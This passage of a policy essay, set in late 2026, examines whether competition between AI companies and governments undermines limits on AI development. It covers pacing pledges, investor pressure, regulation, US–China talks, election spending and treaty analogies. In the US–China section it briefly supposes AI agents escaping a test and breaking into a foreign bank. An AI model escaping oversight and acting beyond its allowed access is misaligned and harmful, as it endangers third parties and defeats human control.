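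Leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within 24 hours that development should slow down. Altman pledged to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. The day before the essay appeared, Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Altman had told employees OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading companies. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin thought the companies saw themselves in a prisoner's dilemma.

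Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In its October safety roadmap, Anthropic set a deadline of 15 January 2027 for a policy framework on the pace of development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. He said the company was acting in advance rather than in response to a security incident. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore,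 2026) also reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones.

According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and related teams, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei admitted they would make up for part of the delay. He said the company would extend the pause if it was not satisfied with its progress on security by January.

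*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described the decision as a pause in general releases. That would be a weaker limit than delaying pretraining, which postpones the model itself. A company that only pauses releases can still use unreleased models internally.

Under Gan's assumption about the value of a head start, a company level with one rival would reduce its chance of winning from 50% to about 47% by waiting six weeks, and to 29% by waiting a year. Anthropic's delay is therefore evidence of restraint, but it hardly tests whether the company would accept a large loss.

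It also did not wait for an agreement with its rivals. Amodei hopes that such steps will start a "race to the top", in which companies copy good practices to attract staff and customers. He asks new employees who joined because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds this useful but suspects that some recruits name the practice because they want to fit in. He also argues that Anthropic speeds up the race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, while trying to start a race on safety. The early spread of safety policies supports Amodei's account, but the practice of making limits depend on what rivals do has since spread among companies too.

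### What would a shared limit measure?

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November that developers agree not to pass a common level of capability until they could monitor their models better. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and for proof of sufficient safeguards before AI crosses each new threshold. They complained that OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

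One proposed measure is perplexity, a model's uncertainty about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 2 is like choosing between two equally likely continuations. Perplexity equals e^L, where L is the model's average prediction error, or cross-entropy loss. OpenAI reported a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on a fixed sample of its own code, or perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.5. Pachocki thinks new capabilities may appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but he isn't proposing that range as the ceiling.

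Developers would need to use the same test to apply a common limit, since results on different texts aren't comparable. A developer could also stay below the limit during pretraining and then make the model more capable through later training, without changing the original measurement. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures. His essay announced no agreement between companies, and OpenAI's statement of 30 November was still a proposal.

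### How owners can push for speed

Shareholders can vote out directors who move too slowly, if their shares carry enough votes. Before a company lists its shares, investors can attach conditions to its next funding round or refuse to join it. In March 2025, for example, SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, on terms that could cut the total to $20 billion if the company did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI had capped its investors' profits, and the reorganisation it completed that October removed the cap.

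Once a company is listed, its share price puts it under pressure every day. Anthropic expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, and had sales of $16 billion in the first half of 2026. At that rate, investors would be paying about 47 times its yearly sales, which makes sense only if they expect enormous growth. A 1% fall in the shares would reduce the company's value by $15 billion, and employees who hold shares would lose money too.

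Long-term spending commitments leave less room for delay. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's share prospectus, put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The company had $131 billion on hand, and its listing on 19 November raised another $81.3 billion, the most any listing has raised. Together these would cover only about a quarter of the commitments. The rest has to come from future sales or new investors.

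Lenders can create the same pressure without a vote. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion at 8% interest to build a data centre, and the equipment loses 30% of its value a year. Leaving the data centre idle for six weeks costs about $440 million in interest and lost value. The company can reduce that loss by using the chips to serve customers or do safety research, so delaying one training run costs much less than leaving the data centre idle.

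AI shares fell after the September calls for restraint. Martin thinks this gives companies a strong reason not to slow down, even if their leaders sincerely want to. He notes that spending on AI might reach 2.5% of American economic output in 2027, so a slowdown could hurt the wider economy. Altman nevertheless said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing.

Anthropic's record share sale also shows that investors will finance a company whose chief executive has publicly called for a slower pace. But Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow frontier development alone, and that it expected to lose to its rivals unless it automated AI research. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so the warning about rivals may overstate the pressure. The six-week delay, announced 11 days after the shares began trading, went somewhat further than Mowshowitz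 had expected. Anthropic may have waited to announce it until the money was secured, but pretraining had been due in November, so the company would soon have had to explain the delay anyway.

### Can the companies resist their investors?

At Anthropic, public investors hold 49.9% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and the seven founders control the other 50.1% through a special share. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the board. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but a board it has chosen could. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against its public mission. The company warns in its prospectus that the mission may lead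 it to delay or give up profitable opportunities.

This structure protects Anthropic from a shareholder revolt, but not from its founders' interest in the share price. Each founder held more than 240 million shares in September. Mowshowitz also found that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. The protection is therefore strongest if the founders want to slow down and investors don't, and weaker if the founders want to go faster.

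At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop a release. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the foundation also controls a large financial stake in the company, which was about 26% after the 2025 reorganisation. It plans to spend this wealth on charitable work, but it may still want the company's value to rise.

There is no well-known case of investors forcing an AI company to reverse a particular safety decision. The closest is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when the non-profit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Investors pressed for his return, Microsoft offered jobs to him and his colleagues, and nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The dispute also endangered employees' planned sale of shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days,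 and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, said the board had not acted over a specific disagreement about safety. But the crisis showed that a board with full legal authority can lose a dispute if investors and employees are prepared to go elsewhere. A chief executive who remembers it may avoid decisions that investors would fight, and there would then be no reversed decision to show the investors' influence.

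### Was competition the cause?

Anthropic's first-year lapses had more ordinary causes. The company finished one round of tests three days late and left some standard techniques out of others. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval rushed the work. In May 2025, eight days before activating its next security standard, it removed some attacks by company insiders from the list of attacks the standard had to withstand, arguing that the relevant dangers didn't require such protection. The timing was convenient for the company, but it may also have been right about the danger, and it didn't mention rivals in its explanation.

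The 2026 incidents also do not clearly show that competition caused the security failures. A configuration error can happen in a monopoly or a university. Competition may have caused haste that made such errors more likely, but proving this would require evidence of the engineers' motives, like that in the Uber case.

Some people oppose broad limits for reasons other than profit. In the essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a researcher at OpenAI and Harvard worries that reducing competition between AI providers would concentrate power, and he favours narrow restrictions aimed at measurable risks. Someone with this view could reject a general pause even if every rival offered to join it.

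The clearest evidence that competition affects these limits is the wording of the policies, since several companies say in advance that their limits may depend on what rivals do. There is less evidence of an orderly race to the bottom. In October 2024, before OpenAI published its clause, Anthropic reserved a right to lower its safeguards in response to rivals. It then dropped its own pledge ten months after OpenAI's clause appeared. The companies may have copied one another or independently noticed the same weakness in promising to stop alone.

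A company can also drop a promise and continue the work behind it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October it completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters, almost three months ahead of its target. OpenAI was planning to update its Preparedness Framework after the Hugging Face incident, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier AI Training Over Safety Concerns After Hugging Face Breach*. Companies may keep improving the safeguards they can manage while refusing to promise to stop development when those safeguards aren't enough.

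### What would count against the competition thesis?

Not every loosened rule is proof of competitive pressure, and even a short pause may matter. If competition is the main reason companies loosen limits, they should be more willing to give up costly ones when careless rivals are close behind than when those rivals are far behind. They should also keep those limits more reliably once a common rule binds all competitors.

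The thesis would be in doubt if companies with no close rivals loosened their limits as often as companies that had them, or if companies kept skipping the same precautions under a well-enforced common rule. Error, greed or disagreement about the danger would then be better explanations. The thesis would also be in doubt if several companies kept expensive limits for a year or more, with their investors' continued support, while less careful rivals took their customers.

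Anthropic has promised to review its delay in January 2027, which offers a small test of the thesis. If its security still falls short and a rival has released a stronger model, extending the delay would be better evidence against the thesis than the original six-week delay was. Restarting and citing the rival would support the thesis. If Anthropic met its security targets and went ahead, outsiders would learn little about how it behaves under pressure, especially if no independent evaluator had checked the work.

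## Have governments set and enforced limits while competing with one another?

A government can impose a rule on every company that sells in its market, but it may hold back if it fears developers abroad will pull ahead. By December 2026, the European Union, several American states and China all had binding rules on AI. The US federal government relied mostly on voluntary promises.

| | Main limits | Enforcer | Largest penalties |
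|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Banned uses, and safety duties for powerful models | European Commission for general-purpose models, mostly national authorities for the rest | 3% of worldwide sales for model developers, 7% for banned uses |
| US federal government | Voluntary promises on controls and audits | No one with legal power | None |
| California | Large developers must publish and follow safety plans and report incidents | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
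| New York, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois | AI therapy, and discrimination by AI at work | State agencies | $10,000 per violation of the therapy law |
| China | AI services for the public, and what they produce | Cyberspace Administration of China and other ministries | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |

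### What can the European Union enforce?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It also regulates general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. If a developer uses more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then test it for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't cover military AI.

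These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order changes and take a model off the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply.

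For a company with sales of about $32 billion a year, Anthropic's rate in the first half of 2026, a 3% fine in Europe would be $960 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million would equal about 16 minutes of the company's sales. If a developer thinks it has a 10% chance of being caught, the expected penalty is $96 million in Europe and $100,000 in California. The European fine could change the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, but California's probably couldn't by itself, although a lawsuit might also frighten customers and investors.

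The Commission issued no well-known fine to a model developer in the first four months of its new powers. This is weak evidence about its willingness to act, because large cases take time. Under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. National regulators have sometimes moved faster under older laws. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority forced OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks, until the company improved its privacy notices and age checks.

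### Why did Europe delay its high-risk rules?

The Act has separate duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Their makers must test them, keep records and let people oversee them. These duties were due to start in August 2026. In July 2025 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, ruled out any delay, saying, "There is no grace period. There is no pause." In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties.

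The amended law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The amendments also ban AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

The Commission's main argument for the delay was that the bodies writing the technical standards were late and many member states had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the rules. But companies and politicians had also been warning that Europe would fall behind. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. In September, Mario Draghi, who had written a report for the Commission on Europe's weak competitiveness, called for a pause in the high-risk rules.

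The delay to the high-risk rules did not extend to the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. This counts against the view that fear of losing the AI race explains the delay, because a government with that fear would probably spare the developers of the most powerful models first. However, most of those developers are American or Chinese, so regulating them does little harm to Europe's own competitive position. The high-risk rules apply to thousands of European banks, manufacturers and employers.

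### The federal government's voluntary accord

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The next month his vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

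Trump wrote in an executive order of December 2025, "To win, United States AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation." The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. After a summit with Xi Jinping in September 2026, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

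On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The Associated Press described the arrangement as self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a company would not break any law by skipping its audit. The public can still hold the companies to their promises, and a later Congress could turn the accord's terms into law.

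US federal authorities enforce some limits on AI. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition in its shops, after the system wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. In 2025 Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The House passed that bill by 409 votes to 2. These limits don't slow the development of stronger models, so they don't give foreign rivals an advantage.

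### How far have the American states gone?

California is home to most of the leading American developers, so it would lose the most if they left. Its governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a demanding safety bill in 2024 and signed a milder one in September 2025. The law took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All developers above the computing threshold must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger.

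The law lets each company decide what level of safety is enough, but penalizes companies that don't follow their own safety plans. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tested this approach in February 2026 by accusing OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its plan required. OpenAI replied that the plan's wording was ambiguous and that it had complied. Only the attorney general can take such a case to court.

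New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which would have banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to drop the ban and cut the fines by 90%. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

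Illinois has regulated particular uses of AI. Since August 2025 it has barred companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional, and since January 2026 it has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers.

Appeals to competition with China haven't always succeeded in Washington. In 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. This left states able to set limits that the technology industry had wanted to prevent. The vote was not clearly a choice of safety over speed, though, because many senators objected to Congress overriding state laws without any national protection to replace them.

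### China's rules are strict, but mainly about public services

Since August 2023, any company in China that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. An official technical standard requires the model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a set of acceptable questions, so a developer can't pass with a model that refuses everything.

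China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and its rules on AI that imitates human companions took effect in July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026) that two of the country's largest technology companies were changing their products to comply. Regulators also act against smaller offenders, and the Cyberspace Administration said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in the first part of a 2025 campaign.

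China enforces burdensome limits on AI while racing the United States. Many of them protect the Communist Party's control of information, which its leaders seem to value more than slightly faster progress in the AI industry. China's 2023 rules exempt AI that a company develops or uses internally without offering it to the public. A Chinese developer could train a very dangerous model and use it for research without breaking them.

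The government also loosened those rules before they took effect. Its first draft required developers to guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final version called only for effective measures to improve the data, and added the aim of encouraging innovation. Fear of falling behind could explain the change, but so could the simpler fact that no developer could guarantee the accuracy of billions of web pages.

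### What came of the US–China dialogue?

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Taiwanese news site UDN reports in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led it. At the Washington summit later that month, the countries agreed to hold another exchange by November and set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that the American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI".

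A channel for governments to warn each other about AI incidents can be useful without limiting anybody. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape during a test and break into a Chinese bank. China might mistake this for an attack by the US government and retaliate. A prompt warning could prevent that, and the US would give up nothing by sending it. But the warning would come after the accident, and the channel wouldn't require the company to reduce the risk of another.

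On 10 November Bessent said he expected the next talks to cover how each side tests advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The clearest result on AI was an understanding that people must take part in major military decisions, which Bessent described on television the next day. It appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition",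 according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), but he also said American developers had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

New American export controls took effect on the day of the meeting. They require licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, so that Chinese companies can't use the chips through data centres there. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, the economist Guo Shan said a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had probably also reduced the chance of AI safety talks, because Chinese officials could see American officials fighting among themselves and didn't know whom to talk to.

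UDN reported that the governments had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. It is unclear whether it took place, and neither side is known to have announced a result. Even a successful meeting would have been an early step. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. An agreement on that would set a limit, whereas the two sides have so far agreed mainly to exchange information.

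### Money from AI companies in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on both sides of the argument over regulation in the November 2026 American elections. They worked mostly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light federal regulation, while Public First wants stricter rules. According to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, a central dispute between the two sides is whether a national law should override state laws.

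The spending and results in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent backers | Venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman | Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |
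| Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave its money to a non-profit linked to Public First on the condition that it not be spent on elections. Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. The backers also gave money elsewhere. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, put the contributions of Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz at $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and those of Brockman and his wife at $50 million.

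Leading the Future's 41 victories are weak evidence that its money worked, because many of its candidates had safe seats. If 40 of its 48 candidates had a 95% chance of winning without help and the other eight had a 40% chance, they would win about 41 seats on average even if the money changed nothing. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

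Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost his Democratic primary in June although Public First spent almost twice as much as its rival. Other legislators may still have taken his defeat as a warning that a strict AI bill could attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising. His defeat also provoked such strong objections from OpenAI employees that Brockman, who had already given $25 million to Leading the Future, withdrew a planned donation of another $25 million.

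In South Carolina, pro-industry groups spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and some of them promised to investigate AI companies. One Democratic representative, Yassamin Ansari, has called for a pause in advanced AI development. But a bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out, and the president can veto it. An industry therefore has to win over far fewer politicians to block a law than to pass one.

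### Do regulators simply lack staff and knowledge?

Europe's late standards and missing authorities are good evidence for this explanation, as is an incident channel with no publicly known staff. A government with too few experts might also regulate intimate images before advanced models because the images are easier to understand.

If a lack of capacity is the main cause, governments should begin enforcing their rules once the standards are ready and the staff are in place, whatever foreign developers are doing. Europe's new deadline of December 2027 offers a test. If the standards are finished but Europe delays again, and officials cite American or Chinese progress, that would point to rivalry. A government that feared falling behind might also deliberately understaff its safety regulator, so hiring records could help, and budget requests would show whether officials had asked for more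 people and been refused.

### Does industry shape the rules?

Regulatory capture occurs when the companies a government is supposed to control gain enough influence to make its rules serve them. Captured officials may talk about China because it sounds better than talking about their donors, so their speeches don't settle whether they are serving those companies or trying to compete with China. Decisions where a company's profits conflict with the goal of competing with other countries are more informative.

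Nvidia earns more if it can sell chips to China, while a government worried about Chinese AI would rather it didn't. The November controls went against Nvidia's interest, which suggests that rivalry with China influences policy. But the United States still lets Nvidia sell China the H200, a less advanced chip that needs a licence, and it exempted companies with American headquarters from the new controls. These exceptions may reflect industry influence, though they could also keep Chinese buyers dependent on American technology.

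The changes to New York's law fit regulatory capture better than rivalry between countries, since a governor doesn't conduct foreign policy. But Hochul may have feared that companies would move elsewhere in the country, which is also competitive pressure. Drafts and correspondence could show which explanation fits better. If a company's lobbyists supplied the amendments and the governor's staff never estimated the cost to New York's economy, capture would be the better explanation.

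Capture can also lead to more regulation. Chatham House, a London think tank, warned in *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) that calls for restraint can entrench the leading companies. For example, a safety rule that cost every developer $20 million a year would take 0.06% of sales at a company with annual sales of $32 billion, but 20% at a start-up with annual sales of $100 million. The large company might welcome such a rule because it keeps competitors out.

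California reduces this problem by exempting smaller companies from its heaviest duties. Anthropic's support for regulation could be sincere, self-interested or both. Safety would be a more believable motive if Anthropic also supported limits that would restrict it more than its smaller rivals, such as a cap on the computing power any one company may use. If it backed only fixed costs and complicated licences, it would more likely be trying to protect its market position. Either way, the motive would not show whether the rule made AI safer.

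### Do officials doubt the danger?

Some officials may refuse limits because they don't think AI is very dangerous. According to VOA, Trump has called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that need watching. Someone who believes this has little reason to accept an expensive safety rule, whether or not other countries are competing.

Officials' responses to a rule that also bound rival countries would help show whether they oppose limits because they doubt the danger or because they fear falling behind. Trump told leaders at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. If he feared only that limits would let China overtake the United States, he should be open to a rule that bound China equally. His blanket refusal suggests that he has another reason, such as doubt about the danger, dislike of international bodies or a wish to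 keep America's lead. He may also think that inspectors could not tell whether China was complying.

CNA also reports that Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both want moderate safety regulations and would work on them together. His response to a specific rule, with inspections that experts in both countries considered reliable, would show how committed he was. If he accepted the rule, mistrust of China would have been the main obstacle to an agreement. If he refused because he thought the rule was unnecessary, doubt about the danger would explain more of the failure to agree. If he agreed that the danger was serious but refused to give up the lead, rivalry would still be the cause.

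## When have rivals kept limits on a dangerous technology, and does AI meet the conditions?

Rivals have sometimes accepted limits despite competition, giving up a profitable chemical and a useful kind of weapons test. They have also secretly broken an arms treaty and openly abandoned a climate treaty. Comparing these cases helps to explain when restraint lasts.

### The ozone treaty

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from harmful sunlight. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs by 1998, and they later agreed to end it. Sunstein (2008) reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that global emissions of ozone-destroying chemicals fell by over 95%.

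Commercial rivalry affected the talks. The United States proposed a 95% cut, while European governments wanted only a freeze. Britain was protecting its own producer, Imperial Chemical Industries. But the American government expected to gain even if it acted alone. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that the treaty's limits would cost the country $21 billion. It valued the health benefits at $1,373 billion if only the United States applied the limits, and $3,575 billion if the world joined.

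If those benefits simply add up, the United States could have stayed out and received $2,202 billion of protection from other countries' cuts at no cost. Joining was worth $3,554 billion after costs, so staying out would have left it $1,352 billion worse off. Keeping the limit was its best choice whatever other countries did, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. The EPA may have wanted a treaty and exaggerated the benefits, but it would have had to exaggerate them 65-fold to make staying out the better choice.

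American manufacturers began to drop their opposition in 1986, apparently because they had made progress on safe substitutes. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and help from a fund that started with $240 million. The treaty also barred its members from trading CFCs with countries that stayed out.

A single factory could still profit by cheating, and some did. Countries reported that CFC production had ended by 2010. But by 2013 the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than before, according to the US atmospheric agency NOAA (2021). Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan helped scientists trace much of the increase in emissions to eastern China. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* estimates that annual emissions there had risen by about 7,000 tonnes. The gas probably went into insulation foam, according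 to NRDC's *Emissions of Ozone-Destroying CFC-11 Back on Decline (Pt. I)*.

Scientists announced the problem in 2018. NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* calls it the treaty's first known substantive violation. Science News reported that by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to their average for 2008 to 2012, and that eastern China accounted for about 60% of the drop.

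The cheating began around 2012 and became public about six years later. The ozone layer could recover from that, but AI develops quickly enough that a violator might finish its project in six years.

### Nuclear tests and missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union had much more reason to fear each other's cheating. In November 1958 they and Britain began an informal pause in nuclear testing. President Eisenhower declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume, though it didn't do so then. The Soviet Union prepared a large series of tests in secret and began it in September 1961. The Americans resumed testing underground two weeks later.

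The treaty that the three countries signed in 1963 lasted better. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. Radioactive debris reveals a test in the atmosphere, whereas a small underground explosion can be mistaken for an earthquake. Negotiators had tried to ban underground tests too, but the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union offered two or three.

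Neither superpower tested in the atmosphere again. A government that broke the ban would have gained little, because it could test most weapons underground and would have expected its rival to resume open-air tests too. When underground tests leaked radioactivity across borders, each government complained about the other's leaks but stayed in the treaty. The two countries later conducted more than a thousand underground tests, so the limit reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race.

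In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences and froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Each side could count the other's silos and radars by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with those satellites. In 1983 American satellites detected a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, at a site where the missile-defence treaty did not allow one. American officials eventually made its removal a condition of further arms agreements. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and dismantled the radar.

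The freeze applied to launchers because satellites could see them. Satellites could not see how many warheads a missile carried, and both countries kept fitting several to each one. A 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles went further by stationing inspectors outside a missile factory in each country, and the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. Satellites and inspectors could expose cheating, but they could not make a government stop. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

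### The treaty the Soviet Union broke in secret

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. Its members promised never to develop or stockpile germs as weapons, but the convention did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and expanded its weapons programme anyway, partly through Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that employed tens of thousands of people.

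The Soviet armed forces stood to gain a weapon that other countries thought the Soviet Union had renounced. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who emigrated in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Outsiders had little chance of detecting the breach, because a tank that grows anthrax looks much like one that makes vaccine.

In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States said publicly in 1980 that it suspected a violation, but under the convention it could do little more than complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. A defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, provided convincing evidence in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted the programme in 1992.

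Rivalry alone doesn't explain this failure. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, partly because it had nuclear weapons and didn't need biological ones. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons and was in the same rivalry, yet it cheated on the treaty.

### Why Kyoto failed where Montreal succeeded

In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, rich countries agreed to limits on the gases that warm the climate. This time European governments wanted strict limits and the United States resisted. Sunstein attributes the reversal to costs and benefits. Leading economists expected the cuts to be expensive for Americans and most of the damage from climate change to fall on other countries. China and other developing countries had no obligations. Before the talks ended, the Senate unanimously opposed any treaty of that kind, and the United States never ratified the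 protocol.

Many countries that accepted emissions limits promised little more than the cuts that economic changes had already produced. Canada promised a real cut but missed it by a wide margin. It announced its withdrawal in 2011, when its environment minister put the cost of complying at about $14 billion, and it faced no penalty for leaving. None of this was hidden, because each country published its own emissions.

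A country that ignored the limit kept cheaper energy and bore only part of the harm, like Steve when he stopped using his filter in the fish-farm story. Sunstein's comparison depends on estimates of climate damage that other economists think are far too low. But governments act on the costs and benefits they expect, and the American government did not believe Kyoto served its interests.

### Did governments race to the bottom on tax and pollution?

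Economists have looked for races to the bottom in ordinary regulation, where they have many more cases to study. The strongest evidence concerns corporate tax. The average rate in OECD countries fell from about 32% in 2000 to about 24% in the early 2020s. Michael Devereux, Ben Lockwood and Michela Redoano studied data on 21 rich countries from 1982 to 1999 and found that when other countries cut their rates by an average of one percentage point, a country cut its own by almost 0.7 of a point.

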